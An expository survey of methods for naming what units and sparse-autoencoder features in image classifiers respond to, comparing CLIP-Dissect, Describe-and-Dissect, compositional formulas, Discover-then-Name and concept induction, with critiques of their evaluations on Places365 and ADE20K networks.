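p(t | x) is the probability CLIP gives to word t for image x, and p(t) estimates how well the word fits the layer's units on average. The weight w(x) is the assumed chance that image x shows what the unit detects. It falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all other images.

An image with zero weight adds log 1, which is zero, so only the top 100 images affect the score. If CLIP assigns a word zero probability on the top image, the term inside the logarithm is 0.002, while on the hundredth image it is 0.03. A poor match near the top therefore lowers a word's score more than one further down, but no single poor match rules the word out. CLIP-Dissect records a unit's activations on all of the roughly 113,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and Broden combined, but uses fewer than 0.1% of them to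 name the unit.

Unlike Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect does not require people to outline concepts in the images. Oikarinen and Weng compared the two methods on the final layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using Broden's images and vocabulary for both. Among the units for the 267 scene classes that Broden also names, CLIP-Dissect named 58% correctly and Network Dissection 44%, even though only Network Dissection used Broden's image labels. CLIP-Dissect also labeled five layers of a ResNet-50 in just under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

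Units in the hidden layers have no class name to serve as a correct answer. Oikarinen and Weng show labels for some of the best-matched units in the last block of the same Places365 ResNet-18. For unit 432, Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect both give "attic", while MILAN gives the vaguer "rooms". For unit 483, Network Dissection gives "water" and CLIP-Dissect gives "kayaking". "Kayaking" is more informative if the unit responds only when there is a boat in the picture, but too narrow if it responds to any stretch of water.

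Network Dissection labels unit 453 "car", MILAN labels it "vehicles" and CLIP-Dissect labels it "chevrolet". Distinguishing makes of car would do little to help a network recognise places, so "car" is probably the best of the three labels. The last term of the SoftWPMI score may explain "chevrolet". If several units in the layer respond to cars, this term lowers the score of "car" because it fits all of them, but it may not lower the score of a brand name.

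CLIP's own associations cause other errors. In early layers of networks trained on ImageNet, CLIP-Dissect gave the label "zebra" to a unit that was probably detecting stripes, and "underwater" to one that was probably detecting blue. The method doesn't use information about where in the picture a unit is active, so it can't distinguish a colour or pattern from the things that usually have it.

These associations can also help. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the final layer of the ImageNet ResNet-50 using CIFAR-100, which contains no pictures of dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect still found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. But a label can therefore name something that none of the top images shows, so a user can't always check it against them.

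The word list is another limit, since no single word means "grass around animals". In *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023) used longer phrases instead. They asked GPT-3, a language model, which features help to recognise each class, and had CLIP choose among the answers by comparing them with the image patches that activated a unit. In a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, they looked at the two units with the most weight in predicting "greenhouse". Their method described one as "a structure made of glass or transparent material" and the other as "a space for plants that is protected from the outside environment".

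Zhao and colleagues point out how closely these phrases fit the category. But GPT-3 wrote the vocabulary from the category names, so the list already included phrases about greenhouses. A unit that responds to rows of leaves or metal frames might receive the same descriptions. The team compared their phrases with those of five human observers, but only through examples.

### Describe-and-Dissect: merging captions

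Describe-and-Dissect, by Bai and colleagues, generates labels without a predefined list. A captioning model called BLIP first writes a caption for each of the unit's top images, including the crops described earlier. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, then removes unnecessary details from the captions and suggests five candidate labels of one to five words that cover most of the captions.

The merging step matters because a caption describes one image, not what several have in common. Without it, one unit was described as "pile of oranges", which fitted only one of its top-activating images, when all they shared was the colour orange.

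To choose among the five candidates, an image generator called Stable Diffusion draws ten pictures of each. The program runs these 50 pictures through the network and ranks them by how strongly they activate the unit. It then takes the five best-ranked pictures for each candidate, squares their ranks and averages the squares. The candidate with the lowest average comes first. The final score also includes how much the generated pictures resemble the unit's original top images, according to CLIP:

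score = (5 − place) × resemblance

Suppose the pictures of "bedside lamps" rank 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, and those of "bedroom interiors" rank 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10. Their average squared ranks are 24 and 53. If the other three candidates do worse, "bedside lamps" gets a factor of 4 and "bedroom interiors" a factor of 3. "Bedroom interiors" can still be chosen, but only if its pictures' similarity to the original photographs is more than a third higher. For a unit in a scene network, that could bring back some of the background that the activation test was meant to rule out.

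Generating pictures slightly raised the average score that raters gave the descriptions, from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5, for 200 units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It changed one unit's description from "visual elements" to "colorful festive settings". The whole procedure takes about 39 seconds per unit. At that rate, the five layers that CLIP-Dissect labelled in four minutes would take about 42 hours, although the two teams used different hardware.

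The language model adds its own errors. Its prompt requires one coherent label, with no option to answer that the captions have nothing in common. For a unit without a clear theme, the model produced "patterned items". For another unit, which probably detects animal ears, its label left out the ears and wrongly included "resting".

The instructions may even affect the wording of the labels. One of their two worked examples gives "red-themed scenes" as the correct answer. The labels Bai and colleagues published for the ResNet-50 include "blue-themed scenes", "green-themed imagery", "dark-themed imagery" and at least four more of the same form. The units may well respond to these colours, but the phrasing probably comes from the example.

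The method also loses anything the captions leave out. Bai and colleagues expect it to miss purely visual properties such as contrast or position. MILAN can in principle learn these properties because its captioning model sees the masked images directly.

### How people rated the descriptions

Oikarinen and Weng had Mechanical Turk workers rate CLIP-Dissect's labels for up to 200 random units in each of five layers. Three workers viewed each unit's ten top-activating images and rated how well the label matched them on a scale from 1 to 5. For the Places365 ResNet-18, the average ratings ranged from 3.33 in the third block to 3.83 in the first convolutional layer. Random words, included as a baseline, averaged 2.61 across this network and the ImageNet ResNet-50, so a label rated 3.5 is less than one point better than a random word.

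In a smaller test, two evaluators judged whether labels for 50 units per layer matched the top images, with "maybe" counting as half a match. For the Places365 network, the average score ranged from 41% in the third block to about 80% in the first layer. Across both networks, the evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of units and contradicted each other on 2.4%.

Bai and colleagues compared four methods directly. They took 50 random units from each of the four blocks of a Places365 ResNet-18, and three workers judged each unit. The workers saw ten top images and four descriptions, rated each description from 1 to 5, and chose the best. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Describe-and-Dissect*, the first version of the paper, list the average ratings for each block:

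| Block | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.56 | 3.08 | 3.39 | 4.18 |
| 2 | 3.03 | 3.00 | 3.45 | 4.22 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 2.98 | 3.46 | 4.08 |
| 4 | 3.60 | 3.49 | 3.77 | 4.10 |
| All | 3.33 | 3.14 | 3.52 | 4.14 |

Workers chose Describe-and-Dissect's description as best for 55% of the units they judged, and CLIP-Dissect's for 19%. The lead was smallest in the last block, where units are most likely to detect whole objects and a single word may be enough. MILAN came last in every block, even though it can write whole phrases and had learned from people's descriptions of other networks trained on Places365. An open vocabulary therefore does not guarantee a better label than one from Broden's fixed list.

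The design of the test probably helped Describe-and-Dissect. Its own procedure selected the images the workers saw, ranking them by mean activation. Bai and colleagues think ranking by maximum activation would have suited MILAN better. The workers also saw no highlighting of the active regions, which are what MILAN and Network Dissection describe. The team discarded about a quarter of the responses because the worker's choice of best description contradicted their own ratings. Bai and colleagues say readers should take such comparisons "with a grain of salt". As in the 2015 study, workers judged only the top images, so the test did not measure recall.

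Bai and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the top images. For each Places365 scene class, they found the unit in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 whose description was closest to the scene's name. They then measured how often a picture of that scene activated the unit more than a picture of a different scene did. The average was 71% for units chosen using Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions and 65% for those chosen using MILAN's, against 50% by chance. This supports the raters' preference for Describe-and-Dissect over MILAN, but the test didn't include CLIP-Dissect.

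Later tests look beyond the top images and rank the methods differently. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) generates images from each description and scores the description by how the unit responds to them. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), people judged images from across the range of activations, and CLIP-Dissect scored higher than Describe-and-Dissect on two networks trained on ImageNet.

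## Units that respond to several things: logical formulas and sparse features

Unit 314 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 responds strongly to operating rooms, castles and bathrooms. A method that writes one short description per unit cannot describe this unit well, because "rooms" would leave out the castles and "buildings" would fit thousands of photographs that barely activate the unit.

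A polysemantic unit responds strongly to several unrelated things. Such units make sense in a network that has to recognise far more things than it has units. Operating rooms and castles rarely appear in the same photograph, so one unit can respond to both while other units distinguish between them. However, someone trying to name the unit may find that its top images look like a random selection, or show only castles if castles activate it most.

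One way to deal with polysemantic units is to write longer descriptions that list the different things each unit responds to. Another is to train a second network that replaces the units with features, in the hope that each feature responds to only one thing. Both methods can match a network's activations more closely than single-word labels do, though this doesn't always make them better explanations.

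### Searching for a formula

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection so that a label can combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not". They described the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. They probed the units with images from ADE20K, whose Broden labels supplied 1,105 concepts covering scenes, objects, parts and colours. They kept Network Dissection's 0.5% threshold and IoU score.

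A formula, like a single concept, covers a region of each picture. "Water OR river" covers every pixel with either label, and adding "AND NOT blue" removes the blue ones, so the program can score a formula exactly as it scores a single word. However, there are about 12 billion ways to combine three of the 1,105 concepts, which is far too many to test. Mu and Andreas therefore used a beam search, which follows up only the most promising candidates:

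1. The program scores every concept on its own and keeps the best ones.
2. It extends each formula it kept with every concept, using "AND", "OR" or "AND NOT". Ten formulas produce about 33,000 new ones.
3. It scores the new formulas, keeps the best ten, and repeats the previous step until the formulas reach the maximum length.

The search can miss the best formula because it drops any formula outside the top ten, even one that would have scored highest with one more concept added.

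For unit 483, "water" alone has an IoU of 0.14 and "river" has 0.08. "Water OR river" reaches 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" reaches 0.16, although another figure in the paper gives 0.13 for the same formula. The formula suggests that the unit responds to the greenish or brownish water of rivers and ponds. This appears to be the unit that CLIP-Dissect labelled "kayaking".

Across the layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Allowing more than ten concepts added little. These are some of the units, with their formulas cut to three concepts:

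| Unit | Best formula | IoU | What the concepts share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower | 0.06 | they are towers |
| 310 | sink OR bathtub OR toilet | 0.16 | they belong in bathrooms |
| 102 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape | 0.12 | they have vertical rails |
| 432 | attic AND NOT floor AND NOT bed | 0.15 | a narrower version of "attic" |
| 439 | bakery OR bank vault OR shopfront | 0.08 | nothing obvious |
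| 314 | operating room OR castle OR bathroom | 0.05 | nothing obvious |

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 random units and their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 of the units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination, while 40 (31%) responded to at least some unrelated things. Of the 88, 50 had formulas whose words were clearly related, as with towers. Another 28 had formulas whose words seemed unrelated but named things that look alike. The remaining 10 detected a narrower version of a labelled concept.

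The 31% depends partly on what the person inspecting the unit notices. Cradles, buses and fire escapes seem unrelated until somebody notices that they all have rails, which Broden doesn't label. The paper also counts one unit as polysemantic because it responds to beds and shelves, although its three-concept formula is "child's room OR dorm room OR youth hostel". Bunk beds are common in all three, so another observer might have called the unit a bunk-bed detector.

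### Why longer formulas score higher

Allowing longer formulas, like enlarging the vocabulary, can never lower a unit's best IoU, so a higher IoU alone doesn't show that the longer formulas explain the unit better.

A concept can also be added to a formula even if little of it overlaps with the unit's region. Suppose the region and "operating room" share 50 pixels and together cover 1,000, so the IoU is 0.05. Castles cover another 400 pixels, and only 30 of them lie inside the region. Adding "OR castle" raises the shared pixels to 80 and the combined pixels to 1,370, because the 370 castle pixels outside the region now count. The IoU rises to 0.058, even though more than 92% of the castle pixels are outside the region.

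Adding a concept with "OR" raises the IoU if the ratio of new pixels inside the unit's region to new pixels outside it is higher than the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.05, just under 5% of the new pixels have to be inside. Random overlap would put about 0.5% of them there, so the unit responds to castles more than chance predicts. But the formula doesn't show whether the unit responds to a concept nearly always or only occasionally.

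The IoU also improves when a formula lists narrow concepts in place of a broader one. For unit 106, the best single label is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts raises the IoU to 0.12 and one of ten raises it to 0.17, by adding pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and several other places, and excluding football fields. Here the longer formula does correct the label, since the unit seems to detect sports fields in general, though a person could describe that in two words.

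Mu and Andreas also see progress in how varied the formulas are. With single concepts, 15 units share the label "pool table", and only 42% of the labels belong to just one unit. With three concepts, 97% do, and with ten concepts every unit has its own formula. They take this as evidence that the units are specialised. However, with billions of formulas available, a difference of a few pixels could easily give two almost identical units different formulas, so I would expect much of this variety even if the units had not specialised at all.

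The network's accuracy provides better evidence that the formulas capture something real. Mu and Andreas measured how often the network classified a picture correctly when a given unit was active. This accuracy tended to be higher for units with a higher IoU, with a correlation of 0.31 for ten-concept formulas and a weaker one for shorter formulas. If the extra concepts had only fitted noise, adding them should not have strengthened the correlation. The correlation still accounts for only about 10% of the variation in accuracy between units.

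### Editing photographs to test a formula

A formula is much more convincing if it predicts the effect of editing a photograph before anyone makes the edit. In this ResNet-18, the 512 units feed directly into the layer that scores the scene classes, so each unit has one weight for each class. Mu and Andreas looked for units that had a large weight for a class but whose formula included something that didn't belong in that kind of scene.

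One unit that strongly supports "viaduct", for example, has the formula "washer OR laundromat OR viaduct". If the formula is right, adding washing machines to a picture should make the network more likely to see a viaduct. Mu and Andreas pasted some onto a photograph of a forest path, and the network's answer changed from "forest path" to "viaduct". They tried the same edited pictures on three other networks trained on Places365:

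| Edit | Change in ResNet-18's answer | Other networks that gave the same new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make the water in a swimming hole blue | swimming hole to grotto | AlexNet, ResNet-50 |
| Paste an igloo into a corridor | corridor to clean room | none |
| Paste a cradle into a street | street to fire escape | DenseNet-161 |
| Paste laundry machines onto a forest path | forest path to viaduct | AlexNet, ResNet-50 |

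Nobody would have thought of these edits from the scene names, and perhaps not from the unit's top images either. They are the paper's best evidence that a formula can both explain a unit and fit its images.

But these are hand-picked examples, and the paper gives no success rate for a larger set. When the team varied the size and position of the pasted objects, small objects usually left the original answer unchanged. The igloo worked quite reliably, the cradle less often.

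The edits also changed more than one unit. Mu and Andreas judged them by the network's answer, which depends on all 512 units, rather than by the targeted unit's activation. The laundry machines fooled an AlexNet without the ResNet's viaduct unit, so the confusion may come from a resemblance that many networks pick up, perhaps between round washer doors and arches. For the blue water, Mu and Andreas suggest that the networks share a bias in their training data. The igloo may be better evidence about a particular unit, because no other network mistook the corridor for a clean room.

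### Separate formulas for weak and strong activations

All these formulas describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) extended the search to the rest. They divided each unit's activations above zero into five ranges using k-means, an algorithm that groups similar values, then searched for the best three-concept formula for each range. They again used the last layer of a Places365 ResNet-18 and images from ADE20K.

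The original method needed more than an hour for one search, so five searches per unit would have taken too long. The team therefore calculated an upper limit on each formula's IoU from quick measurements, such as the size of each concept's region and the box around it. The program can skip any formula whose limit is lower than a score it has already found, without missing a better one. In a test on 100 units, this cut the average number of formulas that needed full scoring from 39,656 to 129, and the time to under two minutes.

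Some units had related formulas across activation ranges. Unit 455 responds to streets, and its formulas describe more specific street settings as the activation rises. Unit 368 instead responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, so its top images would show only part of what it responds to.

La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated things somewhere in their activation range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found among the strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues call their count subjective. Their test is also stricter, because a unit with five formulas has more chances to include something unrelated.

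The five ranges also show how misleading a high IoU can be:

| Activation range | Average IoU | Units with a generic formula | Answers that changed when the team masked this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

The generic formulas are mostly lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey". They have the highest IoU but explain the least, because La Rosa and colleagues got similar formulas for every activation range when they applied the method to untrained networks.

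Two large regions have a high IoU even when they overlap by chance. If a unit's region and a formula each cover a random half of the pixels, they share a quarter of all pixels and together cover three quarters, so the IoU is one third. Common colours and a unit's weak activations both cover much of each photograph. Averaged over all five activation ranges, the method's IoU is 0.15, nearly twice the 0.08 of ordinary three-concept formulas, but most of that advantage comes from the two weakest ranges.

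The last column of the table suggests that researchers can't ignore the weaker activations. Masking any range changed roughly one answer in ten, and ranges 2 to 4 mattered almost as much as the strongest. This test shows that the network uses these activations, but not that the formulas describe them correctly.

La Rosa and colleagues also compared single labels with formulas using a measure that doesn't depend on overlap. They hid everything in a photograph except the parts that a label or formula covers, then measured how similar the unit's activations were to those on the full photograph, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. For the strongest activations, single concepts scored 0.62 and three-concept formulas scored 0.57, even though the formulas had a higher IoU (0.08 against 0.05). By this measure, the longer formulas were no better at identifying the parts of a photograph that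 drive the unit's activations.

The comparison probably favours the single labels because many of them name whole scenes. A scene label covers the entire picture, so nothing is hidden and the activations stay the same. But the formulas also leave most of a unit's behaviour unexplained. On average, they cover only 15% of the area where the unit is strongly active, compared with 14% for single concepts.

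### Replacing units with sparse features

A logical formula is an attempt to describe the mixture of things a unit responds to, while sparse autoencoders are meant to separate that mixture into individual features. Sparse autoencoders rest on the idea, explained by Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. These directions overlap, so a single unit takes part in many features. Researchers call this superposition.

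A sparse autoencoder has two parts. An encoder turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of feature values, setting negative ones to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up one fixed vector for each feature, multiplied by that feature's value. In the basic design, training minimises

loss = ‖rebuilt activations − original activations‖² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

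The first term makes the features preserve the information in the layer. The second is a penalty that pushes most feature values to zero, so only some features are active for any one image. A larger λ gives sparser features but a less accurate reconstruction. Nothing in the loss refers to words or objects, so training can produce sparse features that reconstruct the layer accurately but that people can't interpret.

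Suppose a layer has two units but has to represent lamps, beds and cars. A lamp gives the activations (1, 0), a bed gives (0, 1) and a car gives (0.7, 0.7), so both units are polysemantic. An autoencoder with three features could rebuild the car's activations from the lamp and bed features, at 0.7 each, or from the car feature alone, at 1. The sparsity penalty is 1.4λ in the first case and λ in the second, so training favours a separate car feature.

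The same penalty can also favour the wrong answer. A bedroom with both a lamp and a bed gives (1, 1). The lamp and bed features can rebuild this with a total value of 2, but the car feature can do it alone with a value of about 1.4. The method works best if overlapping features rarely occur together. That is a risky assumption for scene photographs, which often show lamps and beds together.

### Discover-then-Name on Places365

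*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) uses a sparse autoencoder to explain how a classifier recognises Places365 scenes. The features come from CLIP rather than from a network trained on Places365. The team trained the autoencoder on CC3M, a large collection of captioned web images, and tested the result on four datasets, including Places365. In the main version, a ResNet-50 from CLIP converts each image into 1,024 numbers, and the autoencoder turns these into 8,192 features.

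CLIP makes naming unusually simple because each feature's decoder vector has the same number of dimensions as CLIP's text vectors, so the program can compare them directly. It picks the word, from the 20,000 most common in English, whose vector points in the direction most similar to the feature's. This step doesn't use the feature's top images, so they can serve as a separate check on the name. In most of the earlier methods, raters judged each name against the same top images that had determined it.

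Rao and colleagues ran this check with 22 internally recruited participants. For each of 15 features, participants saw 12 top images, four each from ImageNet, Places365 and CC3M. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the feature's name described it. For comparison, they rated nine of CLIP's original 1,024 values, with names from CLIP-Dissect. Participants generally rated the sparse features as more consistent and their names as more accurate.

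However, the features whose vectors were furthest from any word did badly, and some consistent features had the wrong name. The sample also included only 15 of the 8,192 features.

The word list explains some of the wrong names. Two features were both named "bridges", although one responds to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the team added those terms to the list, keeping the features and their top images the same, each feature got the right name. Removing the word for bridge instead changed the names to "prague" and "lisbon", cities that have a famous bridge of the right type.

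Rao and colleagues trained a simple scene classifier whose only inputs are the features. For each class, it multiplies each feature's value by a weight and adds up the results. This is called a concept bottleneck model because everything the classifier uses has to pass through the named features. It classified 53.5% of Places365 images correctly, compared with 52.7% for the best earlier bottleneck model in the comparison. A similar classifier that used CLIP's original values reached 53.4%, so splitting the representation into features did not reduce accuracy on scenes.

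This design makes local and global explanations easy to produce. A local explanation lists the features that contributed most to the class chosen for one photograph. A global explanation lists the features with the highest average contribution to a class over all its validation images. The global explanation of "playground" includes "ladder", "benches", "swings" and "park", while that of "playroom" includes "rainbow", "birthdays" and "pooh".

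Some of these explanations are circular. The list for "cliff" includes "cliffs", and the list for "harbor" includes "harbor". Rao and colleagues left such words in because the method is meant to work without advance knowledge of the classes. Saying that the model recognises a harbour by its "harbor" feature doesn't explain what in the picture activates that feature.

The contributions in each list add up exactly to the class score, but a feature's name can still be wrong. When the classifier mistook an indoor bus station for an airport terminal, one of the top features was "plane", although the picture contained no plane. It also mistook a lagoon for a lake, with "canoeing" as the top feature, although there was no canoe. The features probably respond partly to the halls where people wait for planes and the water where people paddle canoes, so the names would be too narrow even if all the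 top images showed planes or canoes.

In another test, Rao and colleagues used the features to predict the labelled attributes of SUN photographs. The predicted and correct lists of attributes overlapped by 18.3% on average, calculated like IoU. Using CLIP to match the photographs directly with the attribute words gave 22.0%. The features were not trained for this task, but the result suggests that their names are only a rough guide to what a photograph contains.

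Removing features and measuring the effect on a classifier gives stronger evidence that their names are accurate than a good match between the names and a row of images. In the Waterbirds dataset, the training photographs always show land birds on land and water birds on water, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier with five features per class, then kept only those named after birds, such as "sparrow" and "gull". Accuracy on land birds in front of water rose from 71.3% to 86.6%. When they removed the bird features instead, it fell to 28.5%. The names were therefore accurate enough to separate birds from backgrounds.

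### How interpretable the features are

Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether features that rebuild a layer's activations accurately are also easy to interpret. They trained autoencoders for 27 combinations of three autoencoder designs, three image networks and three datasets. The datasets were CUB (photographs of birds), 100 ImageNet classes and Caltech 101, so the results may not carry over to scenes.

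Their main test measures how well a description of a feature predicts its activations. They divided each image into 16 patches and had a vision-language model caption each one. A language model read the captions and activations for five of the feature's top images and described what the feature responds to. It then predicted the activations in five other top images and five random ones, using only that description and the new images' captions. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

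| Autoencoder design | Share of features active | Variation in activations reproduced | Average prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla (with a penalty, as above) | about 50% | 93% to 99% | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| TopK (keeps a fixed number of features) | about 20% | 90% to 99% | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit (picks features one by one) | about 0.8% | 89% to 99% | 0.28 to 0.43 |

All the autoencoders reproduced the activations well, but none had an average prediction score above 0.43. The TopK features were sparser than the vanilla ones but harder to predict, so sparsity alone didn't determine the score.

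Chiaburu and colleagues say it is unclear how much the features themselves contribute to the low scores, because the captions lose visual detail and the language model can misread them. Shuffling the captions in one setup reduced the score from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the test does measure something. The team also asked 16 people to do the same task for two features, which responded to branches and water. Across 14 images, the people's scores and the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62, but with so few images the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

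Other measures of interpretability didn't settle the question. One scores a feature highly if the images that activate it resemble each other, which is close to what people look for in a row of top images. Chiaburu and colleagues found no strong correlation between this measure and the prediction score, and they conclude that no single measure is enough. They also compared autoencoders only with each other, so their results don't show whether the features are easier to interpret than the network's own units.

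Researchers still often name features from their top images. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained autoencoders on several layers of two ImageNet networks. They then had GPT-5.5, a vision-language model, describe what the 25 training images that most activated each feature had in common. The descriptions tended to fit new ImageNet photographs better than distorted pictures or pictures of unfamiliar things that also activated the features.

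## Whether a label holds on a different set of images

A label for an ordinary unit, like a description of a sparse feature, can fail on new images because it may depend as much on the images searched as on the unit. One way to check the label is to label the unit again using another probing dataset. Another is to collect new photographs of what the label describes and see whether they activate the unit.

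### Two labels for the same unit

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran Network Dissection twice on the same ResNet-18 trained on Places365. One run searched 19,733 images from ADE20K and the other 10,103 images from Pascal, a collection of everyday photographs. Both are parts of Broden, which Network Dissection normally searches as a whole. Both runs used a cut-off of 0.04.

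In the layer they examined, 123 units passed the cut-off with both collections. The paper's main text says that 60 of these (49%) received very different labels, while its appendix says 69 (56%). The counts may differ because somebody has to judge which labels are similar enough. The paper treats "runway" and "airplane" as a match, for example, which a stricter judge might not. These are some of the units:

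| Unit | Label with ADE20K | IoU | Label with Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 484 | water | 0.15 | water | 0.10 |
| 435 | runway | 0.07 | airplane | 0.19 |
| 386 | autobus | 0.07 | bus | 0.20 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.07 | horse | 0.17 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.19 | TV monitor | 0.09 |
| 384 | washer | 0.04 | bicycle | 0.20 |
| 257 | tent | 0.04 | bus | 0.28 |

Seven of the 123 units are labeled "pool table" with ADE20K, but with Pascal they are labeled as detecting airplanes, birds, ceilings, food, horses, motorbikes and TV monitors. The comparison leaves out every unit that passed the cut-off with only one collection, so it probably understates how often the result changes.

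Pascal and ADE20K contain different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20K's. Pictures of the same type of scene also differ. ADE20K's bedroom photographs show whole rooms, while Pascal's tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible.

Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether the units were simply polysemantic, and found that only 7 of the 69 reached an IoU of 0.04 for both of their labels. But this check can easily miss a polysemantic unit. Suppose a unit is active on every pool table and every horse, and on nothing else. If a collection has 1,000 pixels of pool table and 20 of horse, the unit's IoU for horses is 20/1,020, or about 0.02, which is below the cut-off.

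Rarity doesn't explain every change, however. The best label for unit 386 is "bus" in both collections. Unit 257 matches Pascal's buses better than unit 386 does, but its best label in ADE20K is "tent", with an IoU of 0.04, so its IoU for buses there can't be higher. If buses were just rarer in ADE20K, unit 257 should still have matched them better than unit 386 did. The buses probably look different in the two collections, perhaps because they are further away in ADE20K, and unit 257 may respond only to buses that look like Pascal's.

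Directions that combine many units are no more stable. For 32 concepts, the team trained one direction in the network's activations on ADE20K and another on Pascal. Each was good at separating images with the concept from images without it, but the two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 would mean they were identical. The directions for "rock" were almost at right angles. The direction found for a concept therefore depends on the dataset used to train it. The two directions may still detect the same thing, since many combinations of units may separate the same images.

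Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. To see how close their own datasets were, they retrained the network's final layer on each one to reproduce the network's original scene predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions for 75.7% of images with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal, so ADE20K is closer to Places365 but still quite different. The advice is hard to follow because few datasets have detailed labels. In 2020, Bau and colleagues worked around this by using a segmentation model to label Places365's own validation images, although those labels include the model's mistakes.

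### Labels from two million classes

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, tested each unit's label on a different set of photographs. They trained a ResNet50V2 on ADE20K to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, streets and skyscrapers. They then labelled the 64 units of a late layer in which each unit outputs one number per image.

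Their method, concept induction, uses logical reasoning to find a label:

1. The program runs 1,370 ADE20K photographs through the network and finds each unit's highest activation.
2. Photographs that reach at least 80% of that value become positive examples. Those at 20% or below become negative examples.
3. The program looks up the objects that people annotated in each photograph in a hierarchy of about two million classes, built from Wikipedia's categories.
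4. A reasoning program called ECII searches for a class, or a combination of classes, that applies to the positive examples and not to the negative ones.

The hierarchy allows labels that don't appear in the photographs' annotations. If it lists skyscrapers as a kind of building, a photograph annotated "skyscraper" also counts as "building". A label can also require two things at once, such as "mountain, bushes".

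ECII ranks labels by coverage, which is the share of all examples that a label classifies correctly. For unit 1, the best label was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994. Coverage can be high even for a useless label if there are few positive examples. With 6 positives and 994 negatives, a label that applied to none of the photographs would also score 0.994. Unit 60's label, "paper_towels, jar", had a coverage of 0.999, yet none of the 87 new photographs collected for that label activated the unit.

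### Testing the labels with a web search

The team found the new photographs by searching Google Images for each label. They tested the label on 80% of the results and confirmed it if at least 80% of those photographs activated the unit. This confirmed labels for 20 of the 50 units that were ever active.

The team then used the remaining photographs to compare each confirmed label with all the others:

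| Unit | Label | Active on the label's photographs | Active on other photographs | Average activation, label's photographs | Average activation, other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cross_walk | 91% | 29% | 4.17 | 0.67 |
| 41 | open_fireplace, coffee_table | 81% | 15% | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| 43 | central_reservation | 98% | 85% | 7.43 | 3.71 |
| 0 | building | 81% | 73% | 2.08 | 1.81 |

The difference was statistically significant for 19 of the 20 units under a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the photographs by activation and tests whether one group tends to rank higher. The exception was "building", with a p-value of 0.0995.

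The 91% includes every crosswalk photograph that activated unit 1 at all, although the paper says that a photograph had to reach 80% of the unit's highest activation, a threshold of 8.72 for unit 1. If 91% of the crosswalk photographs had reached that threshold, their average activation would be at least 7.9, but it is 4.17. A follow-up paper, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), also lists the same confirmation percentages for several of these units under "greater than 0".

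The "building" result may understate how well the unit detects buildings. The other photographs came from searches for labels such as "skyscraper" and "road", and many of them must show buildings. A perfect building detector would have been active on those too.

The "cross_walk" result has the opposite problem. *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, a later journal article by Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, also reports labels that GPT-4 produced from the same object annotations. GPT-4 labeled unit 1 "Street Scene". In the same kind of test, the unit was active on 90.5% of street-scene photographs and 30.4% of others, almost exactly the figures for crosswalks. Half of the 20 confirmed concept-induction labels name household things such as taps and teapots, so a unit that responds to streets in general would pass as a crosswalk detector.

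Many of the other photographs that activated unit 1 came from searches for "central_reservation", "road, car" and "fire_hydrant", and Dalal and colleagues suggest that other parts of roads triggered it. Most of the crosswalk pictures they show that did not activate it were computer-generated, whereas the label came from ADE20K photographs, so those misses may reflect the style of the pictures more than their subject.

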